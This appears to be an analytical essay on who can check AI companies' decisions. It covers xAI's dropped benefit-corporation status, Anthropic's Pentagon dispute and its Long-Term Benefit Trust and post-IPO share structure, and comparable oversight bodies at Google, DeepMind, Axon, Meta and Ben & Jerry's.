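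xAI stopped being a public benefit corporation, and although the records were public throughout, apparently few people checked them. A year later, Fortune (2025) still listed it as one. xAI has since taken the name SpaceXAI, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026).

xAI's conduct before and after it dropped its benefit corporation status tells us little about the status's effect on safety, because xAI held it for only about a year, while it was still building its first products. The timing does suggest that the reporting requirement mattered more to xAI than the public purpose did. A company founded in 2023 would presumably have owed its first annual report around 2024, and dropping the status spared xAI from publishing later ones.

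It is more telling that nobody noticed the charter's removal. If the charter had been forcing xAI to do something expensive, removing it should have led to a visible change, such as a cancelled project, an abandoned policy or at least a complaint from an employee. Instead, the evidence was a filing in a state database. Musk controlled the company, so no one could refuse him.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

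Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test of a benefit corporation comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Anthropic had already faced such a test in early 2026.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still banned using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The US Defense Department wanted the right to use Claude for anything lawful. The dates up to March come from the appeals court's opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) summarizes.

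| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts |
| February 24 | Hegseth meets Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gives the company until February 27 to accept |
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally declares Claude a "significant supply chain risk" |
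| March 6 | The department orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| August 27 | A federal judge in California rules for Anthropic |
| September 25 | A federal appeals court in Washington rules for the department, 2–1 |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The penalty was unusual because the government typically applies this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). It could also cost Anthropic more than its direct sales to the military, because the department was also concerned about contractors that build Claude into the department's systems.

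The courts disagree about whether the risk was real. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that the California judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* adds that the retaliation was for Anthropic's public criticism of the government's position in the negotiations. A month later, two of the three appeals judges in Washington concluded that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes the ruling as a victory for President Trump.

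Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had not announced its answer by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favor of the executive. The exclusion stands unless the court reverses this ruling too.

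### Charter, founders or market?

Anthropic gave up business and accepted a serious penalty, more than most companies do for a stated principle. But that doesn't prove the charter made it refuse.

Under the same charter, founders who wanted to sign could have argued that a democratic country's military should have the best AI, or that Anthropic would have more influence over how the military used Claude if it kept the contract. A reasonable person could approve of the decision for either reason, so it would pass Delaware's test. Citizens under surveillance could not sue, and a stockholder who sued would almost certainly lose.

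The same founders could also have refused at an ordinary corporation, on the grounds that accepting would drive away staff and customers, or expose the company to blame if an autonomous weapon killed the wrong people. An ordinary board can make that kind of business judgment with little legal risk.

The refusal therefore came mostly from the founders. Amodei met Hegseth himself, and the company refused two days later. Anthropic had written the two bans into its contracts before the dispute began, and there is no public sign that outside directors or stockholders had to push management to defend them. OpenAI Group is also a public benefit corporation and has a stricter rule on safety decisions, yet it has a contract with the Pentagon. The terms of the two companies' deals may differ, but the comparison makes it hard to credit Anthropic's legal form for the refusal.

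Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon because of its commercial revenue. The company had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to a company filing that Lévesque cites, so losing the Pentagon's business hurt but did not threaten its survival. A startup that depended on the military for half of its income might have had the same principles and signed anyway. Anthropic may also have expected refusing to attract customers and recruits, although it would have been rash to count on that in February, when a cabinet secretary was threatening the company.

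Lévesque argues that the leading AI companies "all ultimately move to the beat of the market", whatever their structure. Anthropic's refusal to sign counts against that claim, because signing was the easier commercial choice. Lévesque could fairly reply that Anthropic had already loosened its terms for this kind of customer and that the dispute was over the last two restrictions.

The charter probably helped a little. It gave the directors an extra defense against any investor who complained about the lost revenue, and it had given investors notice that the company might do something like this. That defense should become more useful now that Anthropic has public stockholders who never met the founders and can sue if they own $2 million of stock.

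Anthropic hasn't emphasized this freedom when pitching itself to those stockholders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the registration filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and presents it as a normal business. A company that expected to rely on its charter would have good reason to be blunter, since investors who had been clearly warned would have less ground for complaint.

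Minutes of the board's discussions in late February could show whether the charter did more than this. The best evidence would be minutes showing that directors wanted to refuse but feared investors would sue, and that they refused because their lawyers told them the charter protected them. Nothing public suggests that this happened.

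## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have the right to choose four of the company's seven directors. This power would matter most if the founders wanted to do something that people with no money at stake thought they shouldn't. The founders probably needed no outside pressure to refuse the Pentagon's terms in February 2026. There is no publicly known case in which directors chosen by the trustees outvoted the founders.

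### How the trust works

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company wanted its directors to have good incentives for weighing profit against the public benefit when a decision could affect people far outside the company. When it closed its Series C funding round, it created a new type of stock, Class T, that only the trust can hold. The stock carries no right to profits but lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors.

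The trust has seats for five trustees, who hold no Anthropic equity and so gain nothing from a profitable launch. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that they serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and fill vacancies themselves by majority vote. They must notify the nominating committee of Anthropic's board before appointing anyone. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee. The founders therefore learn of a prospective trustee in advance and can object, but they have no veto.

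Letting trustees choose their successors protects the trust from managers who want friendlier trustees. It also makes the first choices unusually important, and Anthropic picked the first five trustees itself. One-year terms make it easy to drop a trustee who has lost interest, but they also mean that a trustee who keeps disagreeing with the others needs their support every year to stay.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, quotes an account by lawyers who advised on the trust's design. According to that account, the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The company and these stockholders would have a motive to sue trustees who were too strict. If the trustees became lazy and appointed whomever management suggested, the company would have no reason to complain, and the stockholders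 probably wouldn't either.

### What the trustees can and cannot do

According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trustees get advance notice of key board actions that may materially affect the company's business or organization. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst loops, gives two examples of actions requiring notice under the charter that applied before the listing, which are transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Selling access to a new model is presumably not a transfer, so the notice rule may not cover an ordinary launch. The trustees also reportedly receive regular safety briefings and can ask for an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports.

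Trustees cannot order the company to delay a model, hire more safety staff or turn down a contract. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the registration filing explicitly denies them authority over daily management and strategy. They can stop company decisions only indirectly, although *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop them. A worried trustee has to persuade the directors the trust elected, who have their own legal duty to balance several interests and can reject the advice. The trustees could then remove those directors and appoint others, but this would take time and attract a lot of attention.

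The trust's influence over a model launch depends mostly on whether it chose directors who were already asking about the tests. If a trustee learned on Monday that Anthropic would launch a model on Thursday, and thought the tests were inadequate, the useful step would be to call a director, who would then have three days to find three more votes.

### From one seat to four

In the original design, the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or Anthropic raised enough money. The trust was due to have a majority by 2027. Anthropic later enlarged the board to seven and gave the trust four seats.

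| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2023 | The trust gains the right to elect one of five directors |
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, joins the board as the trust's first choice |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, joins; the trust now has the right to elect four of seven directors |
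| April 14, 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joins, and the trust's choices become a majority |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns |
| October 7, 2026 | Kreps's seat is still empty |
| November 19, 2026 | Anthropic's shares begin trading |

The trust took until May 2024 to choose its first director, and its choices held a majority of board seats only briefly. They were four of the seven sitting directors from mid-April until Kreps left in May, and three of six after that. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. The Amodeis and the investors' director, Yasmin Razavi, could therefore outvote the trust's three directors on most questions.

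Kingston, a business ethics professor, answered "Kinda" when asked whether the trust elects a majority of the board as promised. Outsiders have had trouble working out which directors the trust chose. Anthropic did not say in its announcement that the trust had appointed Liddell, but loops ruled out the other seats and inferred that the trust had.

An independent director for a company worth more than a trillion dollars is hard to find, especially one without business ties to AI. The trustees may have had a good candidate who needed months to leave another job. But the trust loses its majority when a seat is empty, so leaving one open from May until at least October, while Anthropic was preparing its largest governance change since 2023, looks like a serious lapse.

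### The company after the listing

Anthropic now has five classes of stock. The table combines the registration filing with accounts by Popular AI and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | Vote | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
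| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote fills the three seats that the trust does not, and decides ordinary shareholder resolutions. The founders win it whenever they agree, however much new stock Anthropic issues. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83, and their combined shares are roughly a tenth of the company. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would not affect the Class F vote. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% and still keep a say in that vote.

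Four of the seven founders must agree on how to use the Class F share. If they can't, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to ordinary shareholders. For example, if three founders supported a resolution, three opposed it and one abstained, and 70% of Class A votes were in favor, then 70% of the Class F votes would be too.

The Class F share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days, while the Class T share has no expiry date. KSL reports that the board will then split into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms. The staggered terms would slow down anyone who bought up Class A shares to take over the general seats. Even a buyer who won all of those seats would have only three of the seven directors while the trust survived.

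The largest outside investors have almost no votes in the company. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, all in Class N stock. Seven technology companies bought $26 billion of new Class N shares alongside the public offering. The suppliers among them still have some leverage through contracts that set the conditions for financing and what happens if Anthropic misses its rent. Zinner notes that these terms don't show that any supplier has used its rights to pressure Anthropic.

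### When four directors oppose a release

Suppose Anthropic has trained a model that can plan and carry out long cyberattacks. The four directors elected by the trust want to delay its release by three months for more tests. The other three, including both Amodeis, want to release it next week.

Management normally decides when to launch a product, so the disagreement first has to reach the board. The board's safety and risk committee is the obvious place to raise it. In late October its members were Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the trust chose. If the full board votes 4–3 for a delay, management has to comply. If Dario Amodei launched anyway, the same four directors could dismiss him as chief executive, but he would keep his seat on the board because the founders' votes elect him to it.

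The result depends on all four of the trust's directors being present. If one seat is empty, the vote is 3–3, and under the charter in force before the listing, Amodei would have broken the tie. His $20 billion of stock would probably not have counted as a conflict of interest. Zinner also notes that filling one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. The trust can therefore fill only three seats by itself, one short of a majority.

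The founders could next use their 50.1% vote, but it wouldn't help them much. They can replace the directors in the three general seats, but those directors already agree with them. They can pass a resolution urging the board to release the model, but Delaware law leaves management to a company's directors, so the resolution would almost certainly be advisory. They cannot remove the other four directors, because that power belongs to the trust. Adding friendly directors wouldn't work either, because the trust's seats must make up a majority of the authorized board. The board would normally have to propose any charter amendment, and the four directors would refuse.

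Persuading one of the four directors to change sides would be much easier. The founders know the model better than Hastings or Narasimhan does, and they could offer a compromise, such as releasing it to a few hundred vetted customers for the first month. They could also ask the trustees to replace a stubborn director. With four trustees in office, that would take three votes.

If persuasion fails, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the registration filing. They would presumably do this by changing or ending the trust's rights, since a company is unlikely to hold an employee vote on whether to release a particular model. This fits Popular AI's description of the employees' Class E votes as covering "specified protections".

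OpenAI's employees reversed their board's decision in 2023 even though they had no vote. Anthropic has given its employees a formal role in a similar conflict. Most of them probably own stock and would lose money from a long delay, which favors the founders. But many joined because they take AI risk seriously, and they might side with four directors who showed them alarming test results. Unlike OpenAI's directors, Anthropic's would have to explain their reasons to employees in order to prevail.

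The founders could also threaten to resign. If at least five left and gave up their places in the founders' company, the Class F share would disappear after 90 days, while the trust would keep its four seats. The founders would therefore lose their formal power by walking out, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of them leave. But the directors would have to take the threat seriously, because a walkout could ruin the business if the best researchers followed the founders to a new lab.

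Anthropic's independent directors could probably delay a model's release by three months without being overridden. Organizing a vote to override the trust at a listed company takes weeks, requires public disclosure, and would alert customers that the directors consider the new model dangerous. The founders would find it easier to run the extra tests. A refusal to release the model at all would be much more likely to be overturned, because the founders would have the time and motive to change the trust.

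### Who can change or end the trust

The rules for overriding the trust have changed several times, and the earlier versions were only partly public.

| Period | Action | Who has to agree | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until November 2025 | Amend the trust's terms | 75% of a specified part of the voting power, or separate majorities of founders' and preferred stock | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | Terminate the trust | A supermajority of investors | Fortune |
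| October 2026, before the listing | Convert the Class T share into ordinary stock | The trust itself, plus a supermajority of several share classes | loops |
| After the listing | Overrule the trust | The founders and employees together | Mowshowitz |

The first rule comes from Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, whose automated check only partly confirmed it. The 75% excluded Class T stock and non-voting preferred stock. Because of the second route, stockholders with 26% of the votes could not necessarily protect the trust.

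The rules from June and October probably apply to different documents, which would explain why one lets investors end the trust and the other requires the trust's consent. loops found nothing in the company's charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such power had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

According to Fortune (2026), Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's because it let investors end the trust. They see a supermajority vote as a reasonable limit on trustees who can give up other people's profits. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* treats the same power as a possibly fatal flaw, since trustees may never do anything stockholders dislike if stockholders can abolish the trust.

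The listing changes both arguments. If Mowshowitz's reading is right, the people who can overrule the trust now work at Anthropic or founded it. Outside investors have therefore lost most of their protection against reckless trustees. Trustees have less to fear from investors who want short-term profits, but they are more exposed to the founders, whose decisions they are supposed to check.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone other than the trust will hold the trust's share. According to KSL, Anthropic describes such provisions in the registration filing as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose, but that is weak protection because Delaware law gives them so much discretion.

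### Evidence of influence

The trust's clearest effect is on how directors are chosen. Without it, investors and founders would have chosen the whole board, though they might have made similar choices. The trust appointed the heads of a software company and a drug company, a founder of Netflix and a former White House official. Any large company might recruit such directors before a stock market listing, and none of the four built a career in AI safety. Appointing someone whom management had opposed would be better evidence of the trust's independence, but no such appointment is publicly known.

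Narasimhan may still be a useful choice for an AI company. Drug companies routinely spend years testing products before they can sell them, and an executive from that industry is used to stopping an expensive project because of bad results. The public does not know whether he has ever argued for stopping a project at Anthropic for that reason.

The creation of the founders' special share is probably the best available test of the trust. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cited two people familiar with the plan to give the founders extra votes, and noted that Anthropic's leaders had never had them. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve the change. The registration filing later confirmed the plan.

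The board would normally have had to approve such a change first. The trust had chosen three of the six sitting directors, and together those three could probably have stopped the plan or demanded something in return. Amodei probably could not have broken a tie, because he had an obvious conflict of interest in a vote to give himself and his co-founders control.

They evidently allowed it. They may have deferred to the founders. They may also have thought it was good for the mission, because the alternative was to let public shareholders elect three directors. The trust kept its four seats, and the directors may have negotiated for that. Minutes of the discussion would show whether they asked for anything.

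Anthropic's board must also consult the trust before approving changes to the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but it does not need the trustees' consent. Anthropic weakened some of the policy's commitments in February 2026, when the trust had already chosen half of the sitting directors. There is no public sign that any trustee or trust-elected director objected. They may have agreed that the old commitments were unrealistic, or secured changes to an even weaker draft.

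The trustees also reportedly advised Anthropic to limit the rollout of Mythos, its model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and Anthropic did restrict access. This would be the closest known case of the trust affecting a release, but the report appears to rely on unnamed sources. Even if it is accurate, Anthropic's management had its own good reasons to be careful with a model that could help criminals break into computers. A draft launch plan from before the advice that gave much wider access would be far better evidence of the trust's influence.

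### Secrecy, founders and expertise

Critics object most often to the trust's secrecy. In early October, loops noted that neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public. The voting agreement might restrict how the trust chooses directors. A private company can reasonably keep many contracts confidential, but Anthropic has publicly presented the trust as a reason to believe the company will behave responsibly, describing it as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI" (Anthropic, 2026). Outsiders can't evaluate that check without knowing what would happen if someone used it.

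A second criticism is that the trustees know too little about AI safety. In October one of the five seats was vacant. The four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Kahn (2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*) expects the listing to put growing pressure on the governance structure the trustees joined.

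The trust used to have more relevant expertise. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, left in 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Another was Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, who had worked on AI policy for years. Zachary Robinson, chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, was also a trustee. When he left, Anthropic published a statement from him praising its leaders' and trustees' commitment to safety.

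Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. This seems right, but the distinction matters less than it might appear because trustees mostly choose directors. Bernanke is probably a good judge of whether someone will stand up to a forceful chief executive. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security, and should be able to follow a technical argument about dangerous capabilities. But at least one trustee ought to be able to read a safety report on a new model and notice what is missing, because otherwise the trustees will depend on Anthropic to tell them when to worry.

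The dispute over founder control is the hardest to settle. In the registration filing, Anthropic describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". In its view, the trust and the founders together protect the company from investors who care only about profit. The founders' share keeps those investors from winning the three general seats, and the trust's share keeps them from winning the other four.

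This is a strong defense against a hostile investor. It does much less if the founders misjudge a risk, perhaps because they are convinced a less careful rival will win unless Anthropic moves faster. The trust then has to restrain them on its own. It also can't protect Anthropic from a government, the source of the most serious threat to its safety rules in early 2026.

In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) discusses the registration filing with Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School. Tallarita has studied both stakeholder governance and unequal voting rights, and Anthropic relies on unequal voting rights to protect interests other than those of its shareholders. They treat Anthropic's structure as an experiment in corporate governance and ask what would make a commitment to safety precautions last when it is in "stark tension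 with profit".

Taking votes away from outside investors only partly removes that tension. If a delayed launch knocked 5% off the share price, each founder would lose about $1 billion on paper, and thousands of employees would lose money too. These same people can overrule the trust. The founders' pledges to give away most of their stock reduce the problem, but each founder would still have about $4 billion at the offer price. The trustees are the only people in the structure with no direct financial reason to want the launch.

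Anthropic also needs profit to pay for its computers. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects the company to ask shareholders for patience during its first years on the stock market while it burns billions of dollars. According to Zinner, about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the year after September 2026, and suppliers will expect payment whether or not the newest model is on sale.

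In the short run, the listing may have made a pause easier to afford. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, more than enough to cover that year's commitments. Directors who want a three-month delay in early 2027 can point out that the company will not run out of cash. Their case will be weaker in a few years if the money is gone and the company still has to pay for the roughly $900 billion of longer-term commitments.

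Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can say no when commercial interests and the mission conflict. For now, four directors can, provided the trust keeps its seats filled and the founders don't win over the staff. The balance will shift toward the trust as the founders retire because, unlike theirs, its share has no expiry date. The trustees' lack of AI safety experience would then be a much bigger problem, because fewer of the people who built the company would be there to make up for it.

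## Advisory boards, independent boards and foundation owners at other companies

OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust are only a few years old, and any disagreements they have had with management mostly happened in private. Similar bodies at other companies have a longer record. Some can only give advice, some can make binding decisions on a narrow subject, and some control the company.

### Google's council and DeepMind's talks

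On March 26, 2019, Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on questions such as face recognition and biased algorithms. Adams reports in *Google Terminates AI Ethics Council After One Week* that the council would have met four times that year and made recommendations. In *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019) recalled that the members were going to spend their whole first meeting, which was a day long, testing Google's draft face recognition policy. Google expected no more than about four days of work from them in total.

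Google's AI ethics council never met. Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* reports that within a week one member had declined the invitation and Google staff were petitioning against another, the head of a right-wing think tank. On April 4 Google closed the council by adding a note to the blog post that had announced it, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019). The council never gave any advice, so nobody learned whether Google would have followed it. Google could close the council easily because it had no contract, budget or legal existence that would have made Google hesitate.

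The founders of DeepMind, the London AI lab that Google bought in 2014, wanted something much stronger. Google agreed at the time of the sale to set up an ethics board but did not disclose its members. DeepMind's leaders later negotiated for more independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) relays a Wall Street Journal report that their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. Google ended the talks in April 2021. Fudzilla reported that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the lab's work.

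DeepMind's leaders had the most bargaining power before the sale to Google. Once Google owned the shares and paid for the computers, they had little to offer in return for independence. They could still have threatened to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, but there is no public sign that they did.

An internal committee can still be useful. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) credit DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. It is unclear whether the committee changed anything over management's opposition.

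DeepMind's remaining independence depended heavily on Hassabis, and in August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive. Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026) reports that he became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the lab. Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) reports that the restructuring followed model delays and several prominent departures. Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a team of about 90 people who work on AI responsibility out of DeepMind and into a division closer to its lobbyists. Some insiders feared that the team would become less independent and worse at spotting risks in new models. No independent body had to approve the move or Google's 2025 decision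 to drop its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, took outside advice more seriously than Google did. It worked for about four years with an ethics board of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon left it out. Axon also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media after the board objected, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022).

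The relationship between Axon and the board broke down over drones armed with Tasers. The board studied the idea for more than a year, and in spring 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a small pilot in which police would use a drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. Its members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need.

A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2 Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, announced that the company would develop Taser drones, linked to live surveillance cameras, for schools and other public places. The board had never considered such a use. According to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), the board's chair, Barry Friedman, had begged Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board,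 as Axon's rules required. Nine of the 12 members resigned on June 6, having "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner".

Axon halted the project, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. The resignations therefore stopped it at least for a while, which the 8–4 vote had not done, but members can resign only once. In September 2022 Axon set up a new advisory council, which is led by an Axon executive vice president and reviews a limited number of products. In April 2023 Axon said it hoped to explore less-lethal robots in the longer term, and that July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. The old board's reports appeared to be gone from Axon's website. In September 2023 Axon still had no armed drone for sale.

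The face recognition decision lasted longer but was also temporary. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a list of 6,341 people, according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025). Smith writes in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (2025) that Axon paused in 2019 because the technology wasn't ready, even though police agencies wanted it. The digital rights group EFF notes that Axon kept researching it during the pause. Friedman told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the Daily Herald, that the company was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or outside vetting.

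Axon delayed a product that customers wanted by six years, which is a real effect and probably the best that any of these advisory boards achieved. The board deserves only part of the credit, because the technology was poor in 2019 and a wrongful arrest would have embarrassed Axon. Axon gave up fairly little by following the advice at first, and the people who gave it had left by the time following it meant giving up much more.

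Advisory boards can also do some harm. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier warn that a company's other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they think the ethics board is assessing them. An AI lab with an advisory board should make sure its safety staff don't treat the board's four days a year as a substitute for their own work.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and can order Meta to restore a post or take it down. All three types of case decision bind the company, according to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, and Meta is not publicly known to have refused to carry one out. The Board also recommends changes to Meta's general policies, but eNCA's *Facebook 'supreme court' admits 'frustrations' in 5 years of work* notes that the company is free to disregard these recommendations.

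In 2023, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence in a Facebook video. The Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but did not suspend the accounts.

The Oversight Board had made 317 recommendations by the time it published *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*. It counts 74% as successes, but this includes recommendations still in progress and those that Meta describes as work it already does. The last group shouldn't count as evidence of influence. To its credit, the Board asks Meta for proof before accepting that a change has happened, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

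Meta publishes the status of the recommendations it was still tracking in the second half of 2025.

| Subject | Complete | In progress | Long term | No further updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Policy | 6 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | 49 | 17 | 2 |

Only 21 of the 89, or 24%, were complete. This understates Meta's overall record, because recommendations it finished earlier have dropped off the list. But much of the 74% could still consist of promises. Meta had finished half of the transparency items and only 14% of the policy items, roughly as one would expect if publishing an explanation is easier than changing a rule.

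Some of the completed changes are useful. Meta began labeling AI-generated content in 2024 on the Board's advice. It also gives users more specific notices when it removes their posts at a government's request. Turner (2026) reports in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that the share of such users who received a notice rose over a year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. Neither change would have burdened Meta much.

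The Board cannot make binding decisions on the matters most important to Meta's business, including how Meta ranks posts, what data it collects, and whether it releases an AI model. It also cannot hear cases about private messages, WhatsApp or Marketplace listings. The Board ruled on Meta's suspension of Donald Trump's accounts in 2021, but it did not review the company's approach to disabling accounts until 2026. That review raised "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026).

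Meta can also rewrite the rules the Board applies. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would loosen its hate speech policies and stop scanning for less serious violations. The Board criticized the changes in April and made 17 recommendations, as The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports, but by then the new policies had been in force for three months.

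Even on its central subject, the Oversight Board often waits years for Meta to respond. After Brazil's 2022 election, it asked Meta to publish figures showing how well its election safeguards work. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta still hadn't done so and had wrongly restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president through its automated systems during another election. A month earlier, the Board had called Meta's rules on AI deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026).

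This public criticism suggests that the Board isn't afraid of Meta, even though Meta funds it. The money goes through a trust, which makes it harder for Meta to punish the Board for a particular ruling. In 2024 Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three years, and it has since extended the funding through 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). But the Board still needs Meta to renew its funding every few years.

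Meta can accept the Oversight Board's binding rulings on posts because any single post is worth almost nothing to the company. An AI lab releases only a few major models a year, and each may be worth billions of dollars. A lab that set up a similar board would probably let it make binding decisions on small matters, such as appeals from banned users, but only give advice on model launches.

### Ben & Jerry's

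When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's for $326 million in 2000, the merger agreement created an independent board whose members choose their own successors. The board's rights are binding, and it has primary responsibility for the company's social mission and for the integrity of its brand, which the owner cares about a great deal. Unilever took responsibility for finances and operations, including choosing the chief executive, though it must consult the board on that choice.

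The two sides mostly got along for two decades. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied Palestinian territory, which the board saw as part of the social mission. Several US states sold their Unilever investments in response. In June 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to its local licensee, which could go on selling the ice cream everywhere under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

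The contract didn't make clear who was right. The board could argue that selling in the occupied territory was a question of mission, and Unilever could argue that selling a business unit was a question of operations. The board sued, and that August a federal judge in New York, Andrew Carter, refused to block the sale. He found that the board had not shown irreparable harm because the risk of customers being confused about the brand's position was too speculative, so he did not have to settle which side the contract favored. The sale had already closed by then, so the board would have needed to undo it.

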